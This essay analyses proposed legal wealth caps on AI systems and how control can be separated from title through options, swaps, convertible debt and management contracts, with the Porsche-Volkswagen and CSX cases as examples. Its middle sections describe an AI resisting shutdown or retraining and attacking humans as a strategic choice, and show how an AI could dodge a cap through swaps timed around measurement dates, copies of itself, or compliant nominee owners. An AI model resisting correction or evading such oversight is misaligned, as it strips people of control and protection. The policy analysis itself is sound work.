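# Control without ownership and limits on AI wealth

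## Limits on AI wealth, and why owning differs from controlling

A wealth cap for AI systems is a proposed legal limit on how much wealth an AI may hold. It would require a larger change in the law, because AI systems generally cannot own property today. In the simplest version, an official would add up everything an AI owns in its own name, a form of legal ownership that lawyers call title, and compare the total with the limit.

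Control is the ability to direct the most important decisions about an asset or business, whoever holds title to it. Title is easy to look up, but it can be a poor guide to control. A person, a company or an AI can run a business, take most of its profits and decide who may buy it without holding title to any part of it. The international accounting standard IFRS 10 and its American counterpart, ASC 810, already require accountants to look for control when one company runs another that it does not formally own. The official or auditor who enforced a wealth cap (the assessor) would need a similar test.

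### What the law allows now

Only a legal person can own property, meaning a human being or an entity, such as a company, that can hold rights and owe duties in its own name. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a paper on how law might govern autonomous systems, reports that no AI had received legal personhood by November 2026. Courts instead hold some legal person responsible for what an AI does. In *Moffatt v Air Canada*, a dispute over wrong information that an airline's chatbot gave a passenger, a Canadian tribunal refused to treat the chatbot as responsible separately from the airline. Likewise, if a trading program makes a million dollars, the money belongs to whoever owns the account.

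Idaho was the first US state to rule out AI personhood by statute. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026), a law review article, recounts how Representative Tammy Nichols warned colleagues in 2022 of orangutans with legal rights, trees that own themselves and brothels with robot staff. The law that followed, Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2023), denies personhood to AI, animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements". Companies and other entities that Idaho recognized before July 1, 2022 keep their status.

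Utah followed in 2024 with *Legal personhood restricted* (Utah Code, 2024), which bars governmental entities from granting legal personhood to an AI or recognizing it in one. The bar on recognition appears to cover an AI that obtained personhood in another state. The ban covers the kind of personhood that companies have as well as the human kind, because the Utah Code (2024) defines legal personhood as the rights and obligations of an individual or those of "a person other than an individual".

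Other states are at earlier stages. In September, Kentucky Representative Adrielle Camuel was introducing a bill to confirm that AI is not a person and that nobody may use it to avoid criminal liability (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*). Ohio had no substantial AI regulation as of November 9, though lawmakers from both parties wanted to pass some before a December deadline (Trau, 2026, *Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends*). *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) counts at least four states that explicitly prohibit AI personhood.

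The Idaho and Utah sections govern who may be a legal person but do not mention who may run one, which leaves a large gap. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern argued that anyone can put an algorithm in control of a limited liability company (LLC), a common and lightly regulated form of business. *Human Indignity* (2018) quotes a summary of his argument. The LLC is already a legal person that can own property, make contracts and hire lawyers, and the algorithm exercises those rights by making the LLC's decisions. The algorithm could then form more companies and put other algorithms in charge of them. Another law professor, Lynn LoPucki, warned in 2018 that this kind of entity law would let algorithms operate beyond the effective reach of regulators.

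Delaware may give legal recognition to AI control without ownership. Hoel and Aguirre report that the state is exploring an entity, similar to a single-member LLC, that an AI agent would run entirely by itself. The AI would make every decision about the entity's assets, but the entity would hold title to them, so an assessor searching for property in the AI's own name would find none.

### The argument for letting AI systems own property

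*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes going much further than Delaware by giving AI systems of roughly human ability or above the right to make contracts, hold property and bring tort claims (lawsuits over harm done to the claimant). The main reason is human safety, and the argument does not depend on whether an AI is conscious. Peter Salib teaches law at the University of Houston, and Simon Goldstein teaches philosophy at the University of Hong Kong.

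Salib and Goldstein start from an AI whose goals differ somewhat from those of the company that owns it. Under present law, the company may switch the AI off or retrain it at will, and it has good commercial reason to, because an AI that shares 80 percent of its owner's goals is worth much more than one that shares 40 percent. The AI can foresee this and does better by resisting. Salib and Goldstein model the result as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by attacking, regardless of what the other does, although both would be better off if neither attacked. In their illustrative payoffs, each side gets 3,000 if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing.

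A contract not to attack would not help, because a successful attack might leave no court to enforce it. But an ordinary court could enforce a small bargain, such as an AI designing a vaccine in return for computing time. In the model, each such exchange brings each side only 3, but they can repeat it, and after 1,667 rounds each has earned more than the 5,000 that a successful attack would have brought. The AI also needs property rights, because it has no reason to earn anything if others may confiscate the proceeds.

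The numbers are schematic and leave out discounting, the preference for gains now over gains later. Salib and Goldstein write that including it would in general just mean more rounds, but this is true only for very patient players. If each round is worth a fraction *d* of the one before, an endless series of 3s adds up to 3/(1 − *d*), which exceeds 5,000 only when *d* is above 0.9994. For parties who trade once a month, this means discounting the future by less than 1 percent a year. Parties who trade thousands of times a year could discount it far more heavily and still pass that threshold. Even when the players are patient enough, mutual attack remains a stable outcome, as Salib and Goldstein acknowledge, so each side still has to believe that the other will keep trading.

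There is an obvious worry about all this, which is that an AI with property gets rich and then uses the money to win the fight it had been avoiding. Salib and Goldstein accept that property rights could raise the danger in this way, under three conditions:

- The AI starts out strong enough to threaten humans but not strong enough to defeat them cheaply.
- It can use its rights to become meaningfully more powerful.
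- The increase carries it past the point where a conflict would cost it much or trade with humans would bring it anything.

Salib and Goldstein think the risk is worth taking, since in their model an AI of this middling strength attacks anyway if it has no rights. But they would attach duties to the rights to keep the AI from becoming ungovernable. It would be barred from investing in weapons or political influence, and from improving its own capabilities without human oversight. It would have to disclose information to regulators, and might also have to log what it uses computing power for and hand over copies of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Penalties would depend on how much a breach helped the AI toward becoming ungovernable, even if it had not yet hurt anyone. Salib and Goldstein would also withhold any general right to privacy, which matters for a wealth cap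 because an assessor could not count assets that the AI was legally allowed to hide.

Property would make these penalties possible. *Law at the Speed of AI* treats the difficulty of punishing an AI as a reason for caution about AI personhood, since a court cannot jail an AI and an AI has no feelings for a sanction to affect. Salib and Goldstein reply, in effect, that an AI with money has something to lose. Fines would work on it for the same reason they work on companies, provided it wants the money for something.

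The proposed duties all restrict what an AI does, but none limits how much it owns, so an AI could own a trillion dollars' worth of farmland and comply with every one. A wealth cap would limit the size of the fortune whatever the AI did with it. This is a practical advantage because the forbidden uses are hard to police one purchase at a time. For example, it can be unclear whether buying a newspaper or sponsoring a think tank is an investment in political influence. An AI below a low enough cap could not buy much influence, however its purchases were classified.

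A poorly designed cap could undo the case for property rights, though. In the model, the AI keeps the peace because its gains from trade will eventually pass 5,000. If those payoffs are read as earnings, a limit of 4,000 on the AI's lifetime earnings would make attack the better choice again. A limit on what it holds at any one time need not have this effect, because the AI could keep trading and spend its earnings on its own projects as they came in. Anyone drafting a cap who accepts Salib and Goldstein's reasoning therefore has a reason to limit holdings rather than income.

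### The argument against

Erik Hoel, of Bicameral Labs, and Anthony Aguirre, president of the non-profit Future of Life Institute, think that granting AI systems almost any rights would be a disaster. They distinguish two routes to personhood. The law recognizes natural personhood in humans because of what they are, and grants juristic personhood to entities such as companies because it is useful.

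Hoel and Aguirre argue that to qualify for natural personhood, an entity must be conscious as a single subject that lasts over time and for which things can go well or badly. They consider current neural networks unlikely to be conscious, and argue that even if these systems were, their swarm-like nature would make it the wrong kind of consciousness. This argument does not apply to the case made by Salib and Goldstein, who compare AI systems to corporations and ask for corporate-style rights.

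Hoel and Aguirre see juristic personhood for AI as a slippery slope. Hoel (2026), in *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”*, points out that companies have collected many person-like rights over several centuries, including the right to spend money on influencing elections, and that an AI running a company would inherit all of these. Unlike companies, AI systems can plead for more rights in their own voices, and people find it easy to think of them as human. They can also copy themselves, so if they ever got the vote, they would soon outvote everyone else.

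Salib and Goldstein give a partial answer by pointing to foreign companies and non-citizen immigrants. Both can make enforceable contracts in the United States, yet non-citizens cannot vote in many of its elections, and this arrangement has been stable. How far the comparison applies to AI seems to me an open question, because no foreign company can duplicate itself overnight.

 

They also expect that humans would withdraw the rights after a serious scare. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) explains that a state creates a corporate person by registering it, whereas it only recognizes natural persons, who already exist. An AI that held property by registration would therefore hold it on whatever terms the state set, which could include a wealth cap.

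Hoel and Aguirre recommend that natural persons keep control over AI systems. They also want AI systems registered and their decisions readable by humans in court, so that nobody can use an AI to escape liability. Registration would also help enforce a cap, since an AI could otherwise split a fortune among copies of itself, each holding less than the cap. But a company's papers may not show who controls it, which is a problem for a human control requirement as well as for a cap. If the papers name a human manager who signs whatever an AI drafts, somebody still has to decide whether the human or the AI controls the company.

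### Ownership as a bundle of rights

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society can separate, assigning whichever ones solve a practical problem. Lawyers often describe outright ownership in a similar way, as several rights held at once. The four that matter most for a wealth cap are the rights to decide how a thing is used, receive the income from it, sell it, and exclude other people from it.

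These rights often belong to different people. A tenant can usually keep the landlord out of a flat that the landlord owns. A trustee decides how to invest a family's money, and the family receives the income.

An invented company shows how far control can be separated from ownership. Northgate Storage owns a refrigerated warehouse worth $10 million, has no debts and makes a profit of $1 million a year. Ruth owns all of its shares. Suppose the law lets an AI make contracts, and Ruth and the company have signed several with the same AI.

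| Right | Who holds it | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| To decide | The AI | A 20-year management contract that Ruth cannot end early |
| To receive income | The AI gets $950,000 a year, Ruth $50,000 | A management fee of 95 percent of profit |
| To sell | The AI | An option to buy Ruth's shares for $10,000 at any time and resell them, with a promise by Ruth not to sell to anyone else |
| To exclude | The AI | An exclusive licence to use the warehouse |
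| Title to the shares | Ruth | The share register |
| Title to the warehouse | Northgate Storage | The land register |

The AI easily passes a $5 million cap on property it holds title to, because the assessor finds that a company owns the warehouse and Ruth owns the company. Yet Ruth has little left beyond $50,000 a year and her name on the register, and the AI can end both for $10,000 whenever it chooses.

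Most real arrangements are less one-sided and so harder to judge. If the AI had only the 95 percent fee, and Ruth ran the warehouse and could sell it when she liked, the AI would have a valuable claim but no control. If it had only the management job, at a flat $60,000 a year and with a month's notice, it would make the daily decisions for as long as Ruth let it. Whether either arrangement should count toward a cap depends on what the cap is for.

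### Limiting what an AI can spend, or what it can command

One aim is to limit the resources an AI can use for its own purposes. Another is to limit the businesses and assets it controls, regardless of who benefits. These two amounts can be very different for the same AI.

An AI might manage a $50 billion pension fund for a flat fee of $1 million a year, under rules that make it invest for the pensioners alone. It can spend only its fee, but it controls how $50 billion is invested, and its choices could move share prices or decide which companies get funding. Another AI might own $2 billion of government bonds and manage nothing. It could buy a great deal tomorrow, but today it directs no business. A cap on spending would restrict the bondholder but not the fund manager, while a cap on how much an AI controls would do roughly the reverse.

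The assessor would also need different facts for each measure. To measure spending power, the assessor adds up the value of everything the AI could use or sell for itself, including cash, investments, the right to future fees, and the profit built into an option like the one over Ruth's shares, and then subtracts what the AI owes. To measure command, the assessor needs evidence of who makes the decisions, and then the full value of the property those decisions govern, without subtracting debt. For example, if Northgate borrows $6 million and buys a second warehouse at that price, the business is worth no more to its owners, because the new debt cancels the new asset. But the AI now directs $16 million of property instead of $10 million.

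The aims overlap where an AI can divert what it manages. An AI that directs a company can use the company's money to buy weapons or political advertising without changing its own balance, so Hoel's point about election spending matters even to a drafter who cares only about purchases. A spending cap would therefore have to cover money that the AI can in practice use for its own ends, even if someone else owns the money. The assessor would also have to find out whether the pension fund's rules actually constrain the AI.

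A statute that pursued both aims would probably need separate limits for money an AI manages for others and money at its own disposal. It may be tolerable for an AI to manage fifty billion dollars for pensioners who can dismiss it, but alarming for it to have that much to use as it chooses.

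## Options, convertible debt and swaps

The AI in the Northgate example held an option that let it buy Ruth's shares for $10,000 at any time. Convertible debt and swaps can also give a party influence over a company, or help it prepare a takeover, while someone else remains the registered shareholder. All three are ordinary financial products, and most people who use them don't want to run a company. An assessor therefore has to decide when such a contract should count toward a wealth cap, and at what amount.

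### How each contract works

A call option gives its holder the right, but not the duty, to buy an asset, such as shares, at a fixed price (the strike price) until a certain date. The holder pays a fee for this right at the start. If the shares rise above the strike price, the holder can exercise the option and buy them at the strike price. If they never do, the holder lets the option lapse and loses only the fee.

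An option to buy a company's shares can affect the company long before anyone exercises it. The owner cannot sell the shares freely, because a buyer who knows about the option will either pay less or insist that the holder give it up first. Managers also have a reason to listen to the option holder, who could soon own the company.

A convertible note is a loan that the lender may exchange for shares in the borrower at a fixed price. Suppose a company has 4 million shares worth $5 each, and an AI lends it $30 million, convertible at $5 a share. The AI is only a creditor until it converts. If it does, the company no longer owes the $30 million and issues 6 million new shares to the AI, which then holds 6 million of 10 million shares, or 60 percent.

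Creditors can have considerable influence through covenants, the promises a borrower makes in a loan contract. A company borrowing from an AI might promise not to borrow more, sell a major asset or pay a dividend without the AI's consent. If it breaks a promise, the AI can usually demand all its money back at once, and a company that has already spent the money may have to accept whatever terms the AI offers. Most covenants only protect the loan, but a lender whose consent the company needs for its annual budget or its choice of chief executive is close to running the company.

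A total return swap reproduces the gains and losses of owning shares without transferring any. Say an AI and a bank sign a one-year swap on 1 million shares that trade at $50. The AI pays 5 percent interest on $50 million plus any fall in the share price, and the bank pays any dividends and any rise in the price. If the shares pay a dividend of $1 and rise to $60, the bank owes $11 million and the AI owes $2.5 million, so the AI gains $8.5 million. If they pay the same dividend but fall to $40, the AI loses $11.5 million. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, in *CSX Corp. v. The Children's Inv. Fund Mgmt* (2011), compared the result to buying the shares with borrowed money. Only money changes hands at the end of a cash-settled swap, but if the parties settle in kind, the AI receives the shares.

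The bank does not want to bet on the share price, so it usually buys 1 million real shares as a hedge, so that gains on the shares offset what it owes on the swap. The bank then owns the shares and can vote them, but has no financial stake in how well the company does. It may vote as its client would like, hoping to win more business, or agree to deliver the shares instead of cash.

### Four ways to count one option

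Take a company worth $100 million. An AI pays $2 million for an option to buy 60 percent of its existing shares for $60 million at any time in the next five years. Two years later the company has doubled in value.

| How the cap counts the option | On the day of purchase | After the company doubles |
|---|---|---|
| At cost | $2 million | $2 million |
| At fair value | About $16 million | About $62 million |
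| As if exercised, counting the shares | $60 million | $120 million |
| As if exercised, counting the whole company | $100 million | $200 million |

Fair value is the price the option would bring in an orderly sale. The figures here come from the Black–Scholes formula, the standard model for pricing options, and assume no dividends, zero interest rates and 30 percent annual volatility in the company's value. The right to buy $120 million of shares for $60 million must be worth at least $60 million, which accounts for most of the later figure, and the rest is the value of being able to wait before deciding whether to buy.

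Cost is the worst of these measures because the parties choose it themselves and it never changes. On these assumptions, the seller accepted $2 million for something worth $16 million. People rarely do that for strangers, so an assessor who found such a gap would want to know what else the seller received.

Fair value is a suitable measure for a cap on what an AI can spend. Under a $50 million limit, the AI complies on the first day and exceeds it once the company's value has doubled, which is right because the AI could then sell the option for about $62 million. Counting the option as if exercised gives nearly the same answer if the assessor subtracts the $60 million the AI would have to pay to exercise it.

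A cap on what an AI commands can go badly wrong if it counts options at fair value. The AI could take over a $100 million company on the first day, but the assessor would record $16 million. The gap is wider if the AI may buy the 60 percent for whatever the shares are worth on the day of purchase, instead of for $60 million. Because the AI can then never get a bargain, the option's fair value stays near zero however large the company grows, apart from anything that a buyer would pay for control itself. Yet the AI can take control whenever it has the money. Fair value measures the profit in the purchase, so it works for options that are deep in the money, with a strike price far below what the shares are worth, but not for options to buy control at market price.

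Swaps raise the same difficulty. The swap on $50 million of shares has a fair value of about zero on the day the parties sign it, since neither owes the other anything yet. If they settle every quarter, its value returns to about zero each time. Any gains appear in the AI's cash balance, where a spending cap would count them, but the position in the company's shares adds almost nothing to the AI's measured wealth.

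Counting every option as if exercised would overstate the AI's control. The right to buy a company for three times its worth gives the holder little control over it, and an AI with $2 million may be unable to raise an exercise price of $60 million. Under IFRS 10, an option counts only if it is a substantive right, meaning that its holder could use it in practice when decisions come up. Lack of cash doesn't always prevent the AI from using an option, however, because it might borrow against the shares or sell the option to a buyer of its choice. A sale would matter even if the cap barred the AI from exercising the option, because the AI would still be choosing the company's next owner.

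### Shares obtainable within 60 days

US securities law has counted some options as shares since the 1970s. Anyone who becomes the beneficial owner of more than 5 percent of a class of a public company's voting shares must disclose it. Under Rule 13d-3 (eCFR, *§ 240.13d-3 Determination of beneficial owner*), a person who has or shares the power to vote or dispose of a share is a beneficial owner, whether that power comes from a contract, an understanding or a relationship.

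A person also counts as owning a share if they have the right to acquire it within 60 days, for example through an option or a conversion. The AI in the example could exercise its option at any time, so it would count as owning 60 percent from the first day. If it could not exercise the option until the fourth year, the shares would normally start to count 60 days before it could. But if it acquired the option with the purpose or effect of changing or influencing control of the company, the shares would count immediately.

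Under this method, shares that do not exist yet, such as those behind a convertible note, count only when calculating the lender's own percentage. The AI with the $30 million note would have 6 million of 10 million shares, or 60 percent, while a founder with 3 million of the present 4 million would still have 75 percent. This is harmless in a disclosure rule, but if a cap used the same method, two AI systems could each count as the majority owner of the same company.

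Rule 13d-3 is more lenient toward lenders who take shares as security for a loan. Certain regulated institutions do not become beneficial owners until they have formally declared a default and decided to vote or sell the shares. The loan must be genuine, and the lender must not have made it to influence control.

Under an anti-evasion clause, Rule 13d-3(b), a person also counts as a beneficial owner if they use a trust, a proxy or any other contract or device to avoid becoming one as part of a plan to evade the reporting rules.

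Congress and the regulators could reasonably draw the definition this broadly because the main consequence is having to file a form. A wealth cap might force an AI to sell a business, so a drafter who borrowed the definition would need to be more certain that the option gave control.

### Convertible securities in merger law

The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires buyers to notify the US competition authorities of certain large purchases and wait before completing them. *§ 802.31* (1978) of the Code of Federal Regulations exempts purchases of convertible voting securities, such as notes that convert into voting shares, whatever their dollar value. Converting them later may require notification.

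Waiting until conversion makes some sense for a merger authority because it can still examine the deal before the votes change hands. A cap could work the same way if the lender had no say in the company until it converted the debt. Files at the FTC, one of the two agencies that receive these notifications, show that lenders sometimes have considerable say before then. In one reply, a staff member treated a purchase of non-voting convertible securities as exempt even though the buyer seemed to be getting a contractual right to name 40 percent of the board. The staff member contrasted this with a buyer who obtains an irrevocable proxy, a lasting authority to vote the underlying shares.

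According to a letter in another FTC file, staff agreed that an exemption applied where holders of convertible securities elected two of seven directors. The rules focus on ordinary votes for directors, and define conversion as exchanging a security for one that "presently" entitles its owner to cast them, according to a further letter sent to the FTC. A wealth cap with the same exemption would not treat an AI as controlling a company if it had lent the company most of its money and chosen two-fifths of its board.

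### Porsche's options on Volkswagen

The sports-car maker Porsche spent 2008 trying to take over Volkswagen (VW), a much larger company. DW's *Porsche Increases VW Stake, Takes Effective Control* reported in September that Porsche's chief executive, Wendelin Wiedeking, intended to raise its stake above 50 percent. The German state of Lower Saxony held just over 20 percent of the votes and could block some decisions.

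On October 26, 2008, Porsche SE disclosed in *Porsche heads for domination agreement* that it held 42.6 percent of VW's ordinary shares, which carry votes, and cash-settled options on another 31.5 percent, for a total of 74.1 percent. It aimed to reach 75 percent in 2009 and then sign a domination agreement, a German contract that lets one company give orders to another's management. Investors had not known about most of the options because German rules did not require Porsche to disclose them, as *Porsche makes a further €6.84bn on VW options* explains.

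These options would pay Porsche the difference between VW's share price and the strike price in cash, but gave it no right to any shares, which it would then buy in the market. With invented prices, if the strike price were €100 and the shares cost €250, Porsche would pay €250 for a share and collect €150 on an option, for a net cost of €100. It would have paid the same with an ordinary option. Cash settlement therefore did not change the cost of the takeover, provided that somebody was willing to sell.

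If the banks that had sold the options held matching shares as hedges, Porsche's 74.1 percent and Lower Saxony's 20 percent left less than 6 percent of VW's shares for everyone else. Short sellers, who had borrowed VW shares and sold them in the hope of buying them back at a lower price, now had to find shares to buy. The price at one stage passed €1,000, according to Porsche SE's *Short Sellers Responsible for Extreme Price Movements in Volkswagen Ordinary Shares* (2008). By late November it was back to about €200, DW reported.

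Porsche denied manipulating the price and said it had not been trading during the rise. But it offered to settle its contracts on up to 5 percent of the ordinary shares, and suggested this might make VW shares easier to trade. Settling a cash contract transfers no shares, so the offer would help only if the banks held VW shares as hedges and sold them once the contracts ended. Porsche evidently expected the banks to hold real shares against its cash-settled position.

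Porsche's options contributed €6.834 billion to its results for the 2007/08 business year, up from €3.593 billion the year before, according to The Auto Channel (2008). Porsche called them hedges for its future purchases, though some commentators thought they were partly speculation. An assessor could count them without settling that dispute, because contracts that paid for a takeover would matter to a cap on command, and the profits would count toward a spending cap.

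Porsche gained its majority of Volkswagen's votes on January 5, 2009, when its share rose to 50.76 percent, as recorded in Volkswagen's *Notices and disclosure of changes regarding the ownership of voting rights*. It later agreed to sell most of the options to Qatar Holding, an investment company of the Qatari state, according to the SWF Institute's *Qatar acquires stake in Porsche SE and majority of options*.

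In the autumn of 2008, Volkswagen's share register showed Porsche holding less than half of the shares. An assessor who checked only the register would have misjudged Porsche's position. It would have been more useful to compare everything Porsche held, including its cash-settled contracts, with the number of shares that anyone else could still buy. The assessor could also have asked the banks on the other side of those contracts what they were holding.

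### The swaps behind the fight for CSX

The banks' holdings were at the center of a dispute over CSX, one of the largest US railroads. The Children's Investment Fund (TCI), a hedge fund, wanted CSX to change its policies and perhaps its management. TCI entered into its first swaps, on 1.4 million CSX shares, on October 20, 2006. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, in *CSX Corporation v. The Children's Investment Fund Management (UK) LLP* (2008), found that TCI had swaps on 8.8 percent of the company by the end of that year and 13.6 percent by mid-February 2007. TCI did not yet own any shares, but one of its partners told CSX that it "owned" 14 percent, and had earlier said that it could convert its swaps into shares at any time.

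TCI spread the swaps over eight banks so that no bank's hedge would pass 5 percent of CSX's shares and require disclosure. Judge Lewis Kaplan found that the banks bought CSX shares to match the swaps almost one for one, on the day of each swap or the day after, though no contract obliged them to. When TCI ended a swap, the bank nearly always sold the same number of shares that day. Kaplan thought TCI had significantly influenced these trades without ordering any, because it knew the banks could not sensibly carry the risk unhedged. Ownership could pass to TCI with "the stroke of a pen" if TCI and a bank agreed to settle a swap in shares instead of cash.

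TCI then began preparing to run its own candidates for the board. In April 2007 it replaced some swaps with shares that it could vote itself, and it soon owned about 4 percent directly. That autumn it moved swaps on 28.4 million shares to Deutsche Bank and on 18 million to Citigroup, leaving swaps on only 1,000 shares with each of the other six banks. Its managing partner, Christopher Hohn, said the two banks were safer in a credit crisis, but conceded he had also considered how they might vote. In December TCI and another fund, 3G, disclosed that they were acting together, and they later sought five of the twelve board seats.

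CSX sued in March 2008, and Kaplan ruled in June. He saw persuasive arguments that TCI was the beneficial owner of at least some of the banks' shares under the ordinary definition, but he did not decide the point and relied instead on the anti-evasion clause. According to the law firm Gibson Dunn (2008), the evidence for a plan to evade included a statement by TCI's chief financial officer to its board that swaps offered "the ability to purchase without disclosure to the market or the company". Kaplan ordered the funds not to break the disclosure rules again but held that he could not stop them from voting.

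The funds owned 8.7 percent of CSX at the time of the ruling, according to Railway Gazette, and McDermott's *Second Circuit Issues Opinion in CSX v. TCI* (2011) recounts that their campaign for board seats succeeded. They won without the votes that had worried CSX. Deutsche Bank did not vote its hedge shares, and apparently neither did Citigroup, according to the funds' own court submission, summarized in M&A Litigation Commentary (2008). The banks might have acted differently without a lawsuit under way. Even unvoted hedge shares help an activist a little, because fewer votes are cast. If banks hold 10 percent of a company and don't vote, a holder of 8.7 percent has about 9.7 percent of the remaining votes.

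On appeal, the three judges of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit could not agree on whether, or when, a party to a swap owns the shares the bank holds, so they left the question open. They asked the lower court for more findings on whether the funds had formed a group to deal in the shares they owned outright. They also explained that they had refused to block the funds' votes because the other shareholders had had enough time to consider the late disclosures before the meeting. Kaplan's use of the anti-evasion clause is a useful example for a drafter, but the appeals court did not endorse it.

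In a similar case involving an AI, an assessor could start by comparing the dates of its swaps with those of the banks' share purchases. Other warning signs would be positions just below a reporting threshold at several banks, or a transfer of swaps between banks shortly before a shareholder vote. Kaplan had emails, board papers and live witnesses as evidence of a plan to evade, though he disbelieved several of the witnesses. Proving what an AI intended would depend much more on whether it had to keep records of its decisions and show them to the assessor.

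### Cash-settled contracts since CSX

In 2022 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which writes the disclosure rules, proposed a simpler approach that would treat holders of certain cash-settled derivatives as beneficial owners of the underlying shares if they held the contracts with the purpose or effect of changing or influencing control. The proposal left out security-based swaps, which the SEC had already covered in guidance in 2011.

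The SEC's *Modernization of Beneficial Ownership Reporting* (2023) dropped the proposal and describes the objections to it. Some commenters argued that cash-settled contracts give no power over votes and that banks do not consult their clients about hedge shares. Others thought the proposal too broad, or complained about having to recalculate their positions every day. Supporters wanted the market to see large hidden positions. The SEC decided that guidance on the existing rule would be enough. Under the guidance, the holder of a cash-settled contract may be a beneficial owner in three situations:

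- The contract, or some arrangement around it, gives the holder power to vote or dispose of the shares.
- The holder uses the contract to avoid beneficial ownership as part of a plan to evade reporting.
- The holder has a right to acquire the shares within 60 days, or at any time if it obtained the right in order to influence control. An informal understanding can create this right even if the contract provides only for cash.

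Based on Kaplan's findings, TCI fits the second description. Porsche might not have fitted any of the descriptions after it announced its position. It was no longer hiding anything, it intended to buy its shares in the market, and nothing it disclosed gave it power over the banks' shares. The abandoned proposal would probably have covered Porsche, because its options were part of an attempt to gain control.

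For a wealth cap, the abandoned test looks like the better model, because an AI should not be able to escape the limit by disclosing its plans. The burden of daily calculation is also a weaker objection when an AI does the arithmetic. The objection that cash contracts often give no power is more serious. One answer would be to count the underlying shares only where the AI sought control or had some influence over their holder, and otherwise to count the contract at fair value.

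The cap would also need a sensible rule for when to measure holdings. The SEC noted that under its old rules, some institutions could hold more than 5 percent of a company all year and avoid reporting it by selling enough shares on the last day. It moved the test from the end of the year to the end of each quarter, and acknowledged that institutions could still avoid reporting this way but that it would cost them more. An AI could do much the same by exchanging its shares for a swap the night before its holdings were measured and reversing the trade the next morning. A limit on its highest holding during the year would be harder to avoid.

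## Management contracts and exclusive licences

The 20-year management contract in the Northgate example would give the AI most of the warehouse business even without its option over Ruth's shares. In a management contract, the owner of a business pays someone else to run it, as hotel owners often pay a hotel chain. Many of these contracts leave the owner in charge, because the manager has to follow a budget the owner approved and can be dismissed by the owner. But a contract can let the manager write the budget, choose the staff and keep most of the profit for decades. The share register is the same in both cases, so an assessor has to read the contract.

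### Terms to look for

A contract's length matters only if the owner cannot end it early. Northgate's AI receives $950,000 a year. If that income is certain for 20 years and the AI's costs are negligible, the contract is worth about $8.1 million. This figure discounts future fees at 10 percent a year, the ratio of Northgate's $1 million annual profit to its $10 million value. If Ruth could dismiss the AI with a month's notice, it could count on only one more month's fee, about $79,000.

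Grounds for termination can be harder to judge. A right to dismiss the manager for fraud protects Ruth but gives her little say in how the business runs. Even a right to dismiss the manager for any reason may be useless if she would have to pay ten years' fees, or if the manager owns the software and customer records the business needs to keep operating.

The fee formula determines who gains or loses when the business does better or worse. Suppose a clinic takes in $10 million a year and spends $5 million on doctors and nurses. The manager spends $3 million on rent, equipment and office staff, which leaves $2 million for the manager and the owner to divide. The table shows how four formulas divide that $2 million, and what happens if revenue falls by a tenth while costs stay the same.

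| Manager's fee | Manager's profit | Owner's profit | Manager's profit after the fall | Owner's profit after the fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat $3.5 million | $0.5m | $1.5m | $0.5m | $0.5m |
| Costs plus 10 percent | $0.3m | $1.7m | $0.3m | $0.7m |
| 45 percent of revenue | $1.5m | $0.5m | $1.05m | −$0.05m |
| Costs plus 90 percent of what is left | $1.8m | $0.2m | $0.9m | $0.1m |

Under either of the first two fees, the owner bears the whole $1 million loss. Under the last, the manager bears $900,000 of it, as a 90 percent shareholder would. Accountants also use the size and variability of a manager's fee to help judge whether the manager is working for itself or for the owner.

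The owner may be unable to enforce any of her rights if the manager controls the bank accounts. If customers pay into an account that only the manager can draw on, the manager can pay itself first and release whatever is left. An owner without cash will struggle to hire a lawyer or a new manager. If the business runs short, the manager can also lend it money and make the loan repayable on the day the contract ends.

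Finally, the contract may restrict the sale of the shares. In the strictest form, the owner cannot sell without the manager's consent and must sell for a token price to anyone the manager names. An AI that could not legally own shares could use this term to pick a compliant human owner and replace them later. Management companies in American medicine do much the same, because the law bars them from owning the practices they run.

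### Medical practices that doctors own on paper

Many US states ban the "corporate practice of medicine", which broadly means that only doctors may own a medical practice or control how it treats patients. California courts have enforced a ban since the late 1920s, and Oregon's ban dates from a 1947 decision by its supreme court. The aim is to keep a company's interest in profit from influencing a doctor's decisions.

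Investors who still want to be in the business set up two companies. As Hooper Lundy's *Oregon Imposes Major Restrictions on PC-MSO Models* explains, a professional corporation employs the doctors and treats the patients, while a management services organization supplies a full set of management services and often the technology. A doctor owns the first company and the investors own the second. Lawyers call this the friendly physician model.

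The arrangement can be harmless, and the law allows managers to handle the business side of a practice. But a brief that the California Attorney General (2026) filed in a dispute over a fertility clinic describes a version that gives the manager more control. The manager picks the doctor who will own the practice, and the doctor promises not to sell without the manager's approval. The manager can end the doctor's contract at any time and choose another doctor to receive the shares. A doctor who tries to dismiss the manager also loses the practice. The manager never owns a share, although under ASC 810 it may have to consolidate the practice, which means including all of the practice's assets and debts in its own financial statements.

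The fertility case, *Art Center Holdings v. WCE CA Art*, grew out of a 2019 deal in which doctors sold a 51 percent stake to Women's Care Enterprises, a private-equity-backed management company that would also provide services for a fee, according to Becker's *California attorney general defends state ban on corporate practice of medicine*. The stake presumably covered the non-medical side of the business, because Holland & Knight (2024) report that one doctor, Mark Surrey, owned all of the corporation that treated patients. Surrey had also signed a continuity agreement that would automatically transfer his shares to another doctor if certain events occurred. The manager ultimately controlled whether one of those events occurred, as Sidley's *Corporate Practice of Medicine Update* (2026) notes.

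In 2024 the trial court found that the manager had practiced medicine without a licence. Ropes & Gray's *California AG Challenges the Enforceability of Succession Agreements in CPOM Models* (2026) quotes the court as saying that the manager could move the practice "from a doctor they disagreed with to a doctor of their choosing". The manager's appeal was still pending in July 2026, according to BBK's *Carbon Health Settlement Adds to California's Growing Scrutiny of MSO/Friendly PC Arrangements* (2026). The outcome matters because succession agreements, which let the manager replace the owner, are a standard part of the model. The law firm Benesch says no court has directly decided whether merely having the right to replace the owner breaks the law.

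### Does an unused right count?

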